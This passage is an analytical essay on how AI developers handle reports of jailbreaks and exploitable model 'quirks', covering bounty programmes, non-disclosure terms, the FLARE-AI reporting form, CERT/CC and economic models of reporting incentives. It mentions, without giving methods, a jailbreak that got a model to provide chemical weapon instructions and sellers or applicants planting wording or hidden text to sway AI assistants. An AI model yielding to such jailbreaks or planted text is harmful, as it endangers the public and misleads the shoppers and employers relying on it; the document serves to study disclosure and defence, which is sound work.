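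There is often nowhere suitable to send a report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of dangerous request, and included evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google offers a thumbs-down button beside each answer, but users can't explain a method through it and get no acknowledgement.

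Programmes that pay for jailbreaks are narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that made the model answer all five of the programme's biological safety questions. It covered one model in one application and ran for two months. OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in such programmes to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless Anthropic consents to publication. But Anthropic supports publishing ordinary security flaws under its main bounty policy, once it has agreed the timing.

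A non-disclosure agreement reduces the value of reporting. A finder who can't talk about the discovery gains little reputation from it, so the bounty has to outweigh the value of silence almost by itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite people on the forum Hacker News who objected to the terms of OpenAI's biological bounty, including one who was interested in the subject but thought the agreement was "a lot to ask". These comments show that the terms annoy some researchers, but not how many reports OpenAI has lost.

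Developers also grade the reports they receive, often by criteria they don't publish. A finder has to describe a jailbreak before learning what it is worth, which is Arrow's information paradox again. If a finder expects a one-in-three chance that the developer will accept a report, a $5,000 bounty is worth about $1,700 before submission. A finder whose report is rejected would be worse off for having submitted it, because the developer would now know how the jailbreak works.

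Anthropic also forbids finders from demanding payment as a condition of disclosure. The rule prevents extortion, but it means a seller can't ask for a price before disclosing the exploit.

Liability might give developers another reason not to answer reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's records of its model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. A report that a hiring model favours irrelevant wording could help a rejected applicant in the same way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention that OpenAI initially supported a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI. That shows concern about lawsuits, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI or anyone else has ignored a report for this reason.

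### Developers' reasons

Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty programme because, it says, a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. It also prefers feedback through the product because this records the model version and conversation its staff need for diagnosis. Kotsovinos and Flynn add that the remedy is long-term training of the whole model. OpenAI has similarly argued that such problems are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

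The point about a user's own session is reasonable for many jailbreaks but doesn't apply to the headphone sentence, which affects other people's purchases. The point about metadata is stronger. A seller may not know which model a shop uses, let alone which version, and one conversation wouldn't show that a sentence had changed the odds.

The claim that repairs are so slow is disputed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Those methods stop a model from giving dangerous answers, such as instructions for building a weapon. They may be less useful for quirks, because a shopping assistant with a quirk still has to recommend some headphones.

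Secrecy is also easier to justify for jailbreaks than for quirks. Publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it could help somebody build a weapon, whereas publishing the headphone sentence would mostly help other headphone sellers. A programme for quirks could therefore let finders publish sooner, perhaps after a short delay for repairs. That would let researchers and consultants build a reputation, though it would hardly tempt a seller who wants to keep the advantage.

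Developers can change their rules when they have a strong reason. Anthropic opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking, and published a framework for rating their severity. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement and may also tell other affected companies, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. They attribute this openness to pressure from the US government, which reportedly caused access to the model to be suspended days after its launch. The government is unlikely to apply similar pressure over a quirk that someone uses to sell headphones.

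### Sending one report to many developers

A quirk may affect several models at once, and a finder who wanted to warn every developer would have to fill in a different form for each. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The paper found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. Many of the AI researchers consulted for the paper didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

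Their alternative, FLARE-AI, is an open-source form that anyone can use to report a problem with any general-purpose AI system. It first asks whether the problem has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the form doesn't accept. The answers determine the later questions, and only six fields are required. The finder can then download a standardised report or choose which developers, public agencies and databases should receive it.

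FLARE-AI defines a flaw broadly enough to include a model quirk. The definition covers conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy, even an unwritten one, about safety, security or other undesirable effects. The reporting form doesn't require the finder's identity, which could matter to someone who has been using an exploit. FLARE-AI doesn't offer a reward, and anonymity makes rewards harder to pay.

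Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) report in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the system came out in July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they already knew about, which helped the designers fix confusing questions. Longpre and colleagues leave the system's effect on the number of reports to future work.

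One recipient of reports is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. Its staff review each report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. According to *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, they can also issue CVE identifiers for AI flaws. To issue one for a model quirk, such as a preference for certain phrases, CERT/CC would first have to accept that the quirk is a vulnerability. The record could then help to establish when the developer learned of it, a date missing from most known cases.

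Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them by a common standard, and warn every affected developer and relevant government body. Finders could publish after a limited delay, and developers would jointly fund the bounties. The clearinghouse would also publish how often people found jailbreaks and how long each developer took to fix them.

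An independent grader would solve part of Arrow's problem, because the company that pays would no longer decide alone what a report is worth. The same arrangement could work for quirks, but the proposal covers only jailbreaks. In 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* set up a separate clearinghouse, but its task is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities.

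### Whether larger bounties bring more reports

Money seems to have a limited effect on people who already look for software flaws. Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng (2021) studied more than 3,800 monthly records from programmes on the bounty platform HackerOne. Oyama and colleagues report that the study found a low elasticity of supply, meaning that the number of reports rose proportionally much less than the bounty. With an elasticity of 0.2, for example, doubling the bounty would bring about 15% more reports. Sridhar and Ng concluded that researchers had mainly non-financial motives. Their data end in 2020, before AI tools made it easy to search for flaws and even easier to write reports about them.

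Some researchers care about bounty payments. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, acknowledged in 2025 that lower rewards make a programme less attractive to some highly skilled people. He still ended curl's bounty in January 2026, after a flood of AI-generated reports.

Larger companies have the same problem. Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, said its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. In October 2026 Google paused its bounty for flaws in its open-source products because of AI submissions (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google had warned in March that some of the reports described flaws that didn't exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

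Platforms and companies have responded with rules that make reporting harder. GitHub now requires a working demonstration. The platform Cantina takes a deposit and keeps it if the report is spam, while Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they have earned a reward. The programming project Node.js doesn't accept reports from people without a track record. These rules keep out strangers such as a headphone seller with one discovery and no history in security.

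Oyama and colleagues ask whether such rules help the companies they are meant to protect. They add two costs to the race between honest researchers and attackers modelled by Gal-Or and colleagues. One is the researcher's cost of taking part, and the other is the company's burden of processing reports. The company's total cost is then

cost = damage from attacks + bounties paid + β × researchers' total search effort

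where β is the processing burden per unit of effort. Researchers join until the expected reward only just covers the cost of taking part. Stricter rules therefore drive some of them away. Attackers don't use the platform, so the rules cost them nothing, and with fewer competitors they find more flaws first.

In the main numerical example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If processing reports costs nothing (β = 0), the company's total cost rises from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's units. At a β of 0.4, the total falls from 16.8 to 15.7 because the company saves more on processing than it loses through attacks. The company breaks even at a β of about 0.21.

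That point depends on how much an attack hurts the company, and falls to about 0.12 if an attack costs 10 units instead of 30. Developers lose little when an assistant recommends the wrong headphones, and checking a claimed quirk can take hundreds of trials. By this reasoning, rules that discourage reports are more likely to save a developer money when the reports concern quirks, even if shoppers would benefit from more reports.

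The company may also misread the results. In the example, each remaining researcher's chance of being the first to find a given flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, so the programme's figures per researcher look better even though the group finds fewer flaws.

Oyama and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and assume that the company leaves its bounty unchanged. In the main example, a company that keeps adjusting the bounty gains nothing from stricter rules, because it can discourage reports just as well by paying less. The model also contains no worthless reports, so it leaves out the main benefit the rules are supposed to bring.

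A filter that removed only worthless reports would be better than a barrier for everyone, but it is hard to build. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and received no bounty because the reviewers wanted proof that somebody could exploit them, which would have required carrying out an attack. A seller asked to prove that a quirk is profitable would already have the proof in their sales records, but handing those over would amount to admitting that they had used the quirk.

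### Why sellers may respond differently

Sridhar and Ng studied people who had already chosen to report flaws. Most of them probably had no legal way to profit from what they found, so even a small reward was better than nothing. The headphone seller, by contrast, can earn about $16,700 by staying silent.

This could make sellers respond to bounties in steps. Once a second seller used the sentence, staying silent was worth $5,600 to each of them. Raising the bounty from $2,000 to $5,000 would persuade neither to report, but raising it to $7,500, OpenAI's top reward for safety flaws, could persuade both. A study that raised or lowered bounties slightly might find no effect and miss the level at which sellers start to report.

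Public credit also matters more to some finders than to others. A researcher can list a discovery on a CV, but a headphone seller gains little from credit on a developer's website and might lose customers. A marketing consultant is somewhere in between, because publishing an exploit ends its value but advertises the consultant's skill. Credit might therefore matter more than cash to a consultant whose best exploit is about to stop working anyway.

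No real seller has had to choose between these sums. A fair test would offer randomly selected sellers or consultants different rewards for reporting a quirk they already use. Recruiting them would be difficult because joining would reveal that they were keeping one secret.

Even a bounty that pays a finder more than staying silent may be poor value for the developer. By the earlier estimate, testing 10,000 phrases on one model in one product category would cost about $16,000, slightly less than a lone seller would want for a single sentence. The developer might therefore do better to search for quirks itself. Bounty hunters could run the same search, and a generous programme might receive thousands of variations on one phrase. Anthropic pays only one bounty for several flaws with the same cause, but it is often unclear whether two phrasings that trigger quirks share a cause.

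Paying for reports makes more sense when the finder knows something a search would miss, such as an unusual combination of wording and placement. It also makes sense for quirks that depend on a particular shop's software, which the developer can't test.

### Protection for people who come forward

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against someone who looks for flaws in good faith. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. Policies that mention AI also tend to be more detailed in other ways, and the survey didn't measure whether safe harbours lead to more reports.

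The usual reporting terms protect researchers better than sellers. Anthropic asks finders not to exploit a flaw beyond the minimum needed to prove it exists, and a seller who has profited from one for a year has gone further than that. Anthropic's promise of protection also binds only Anthropic, so it would not stop a shop from removing the seller's listings or a competitor from suing.

This matters little to the headphone seller, because rewording a true sentence is probably lawful anyway. It matters more to somebody who has hidden text in documents. An amnesty for past use could encourage that person to report, much as competition authorities reduce or cancel the fine of the first cartel member to confess. The first person to report would be safe, and everyone else using the same trick would have to worry that someone might report before them. The programmes described above don't offer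 such an amnesty.

### Penalties for use

A penalty makes silence less attractive only if the finder thinks they might be caught. At the 2% monthly chance of detection used earlier, the headphone seller would be better off taking a $5,000 bounty only if the penalty were more than $70,000. If better monitoring raised that chance to 5%, a $25,000 penalty would be enough. Improving detection may therefore be more practical than threatening small businesses with ruinous fines.

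The evidence on deterrence is weak. The share of résumés with hidden text fell in 2025 as employers became more aware of it, but applicants may have switched to AI writing tools. ICML rejected 497 papers over reviewers' misuse of AI, which shows that an organisation can impose penalties on a large scale when it has good evidence. A shop would rarely have such clear evidence about a visible sentence, and punishing true statements would hurt honest sellers who happened to use the same words.

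Penalties can also discourage reports. Someone who has used an exploit and fears punishment has a reason to stay silent even after the exploit stops making money, unless an amnesty covers people who report.

### Paying competitors to report

Rivals lose money when another seller uses an exploit, so they may need less persuasion to report it than the user would. In the example with four headphone sellers, a rival who discovers the sentence while only one seller is using it can earn $1,000 a month more by copying it than by having the developer remove the quirk. At a hazard rate of 0.17, that advantage is worth about $5,600. A larger reward would favour reporting if the repair was quick, though the lone user would want three times as much as the rival.

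A rival who has noticed only a suspicious rise in the rankings can't copy the trick, and might report it without being paid. Under its old abuse rules, Google would have rejected such a complaint, because it paid for techniques and not for the names of suspected cheats. That restriction keeps out complaints based on grudges or guesses. A shop could relax it by paying for a complaint only after its own test confirmed that the suspected cheat's wording had changed the model's choices.

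Such rewards would still attract many mistaken complaints, and handling them would burden the shop with the kind of work that led curl to close its programme.

### Changing models more often

Each model update may end an exploit by accident, so more frequent updates make silence less valuable. In the headphone example, a $5,000 bounty is worth more than silence only if the total hazard rate exceeds 0.39 a month. Detection and rediscovery account for 0.06, so updates would have to contribute the other 0.33. If a wording has a 50% chance of surviving each update, the developer would have to change the model about every two months to reach that rate.

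Some quirks would probably survive many updates, since sales language worked on models from several companies. Frequent updates also burden deployers, who must retest their products each time, and honest sellers whose rankings change for no visible reason.

A shop could instead divide its requests at random among three models. If the headphone sentence worked on only one of them, the sentence would earn a third as much, and staying silent about it would be worth about $5,600 from the start. This reduction would be smaller if the models shared the quirk, as they often do.

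Both measures favour sellers who can test new wordings automatically. They also give the developer less reason to pay for reports, since the next version may remove the reported quirk anyway.
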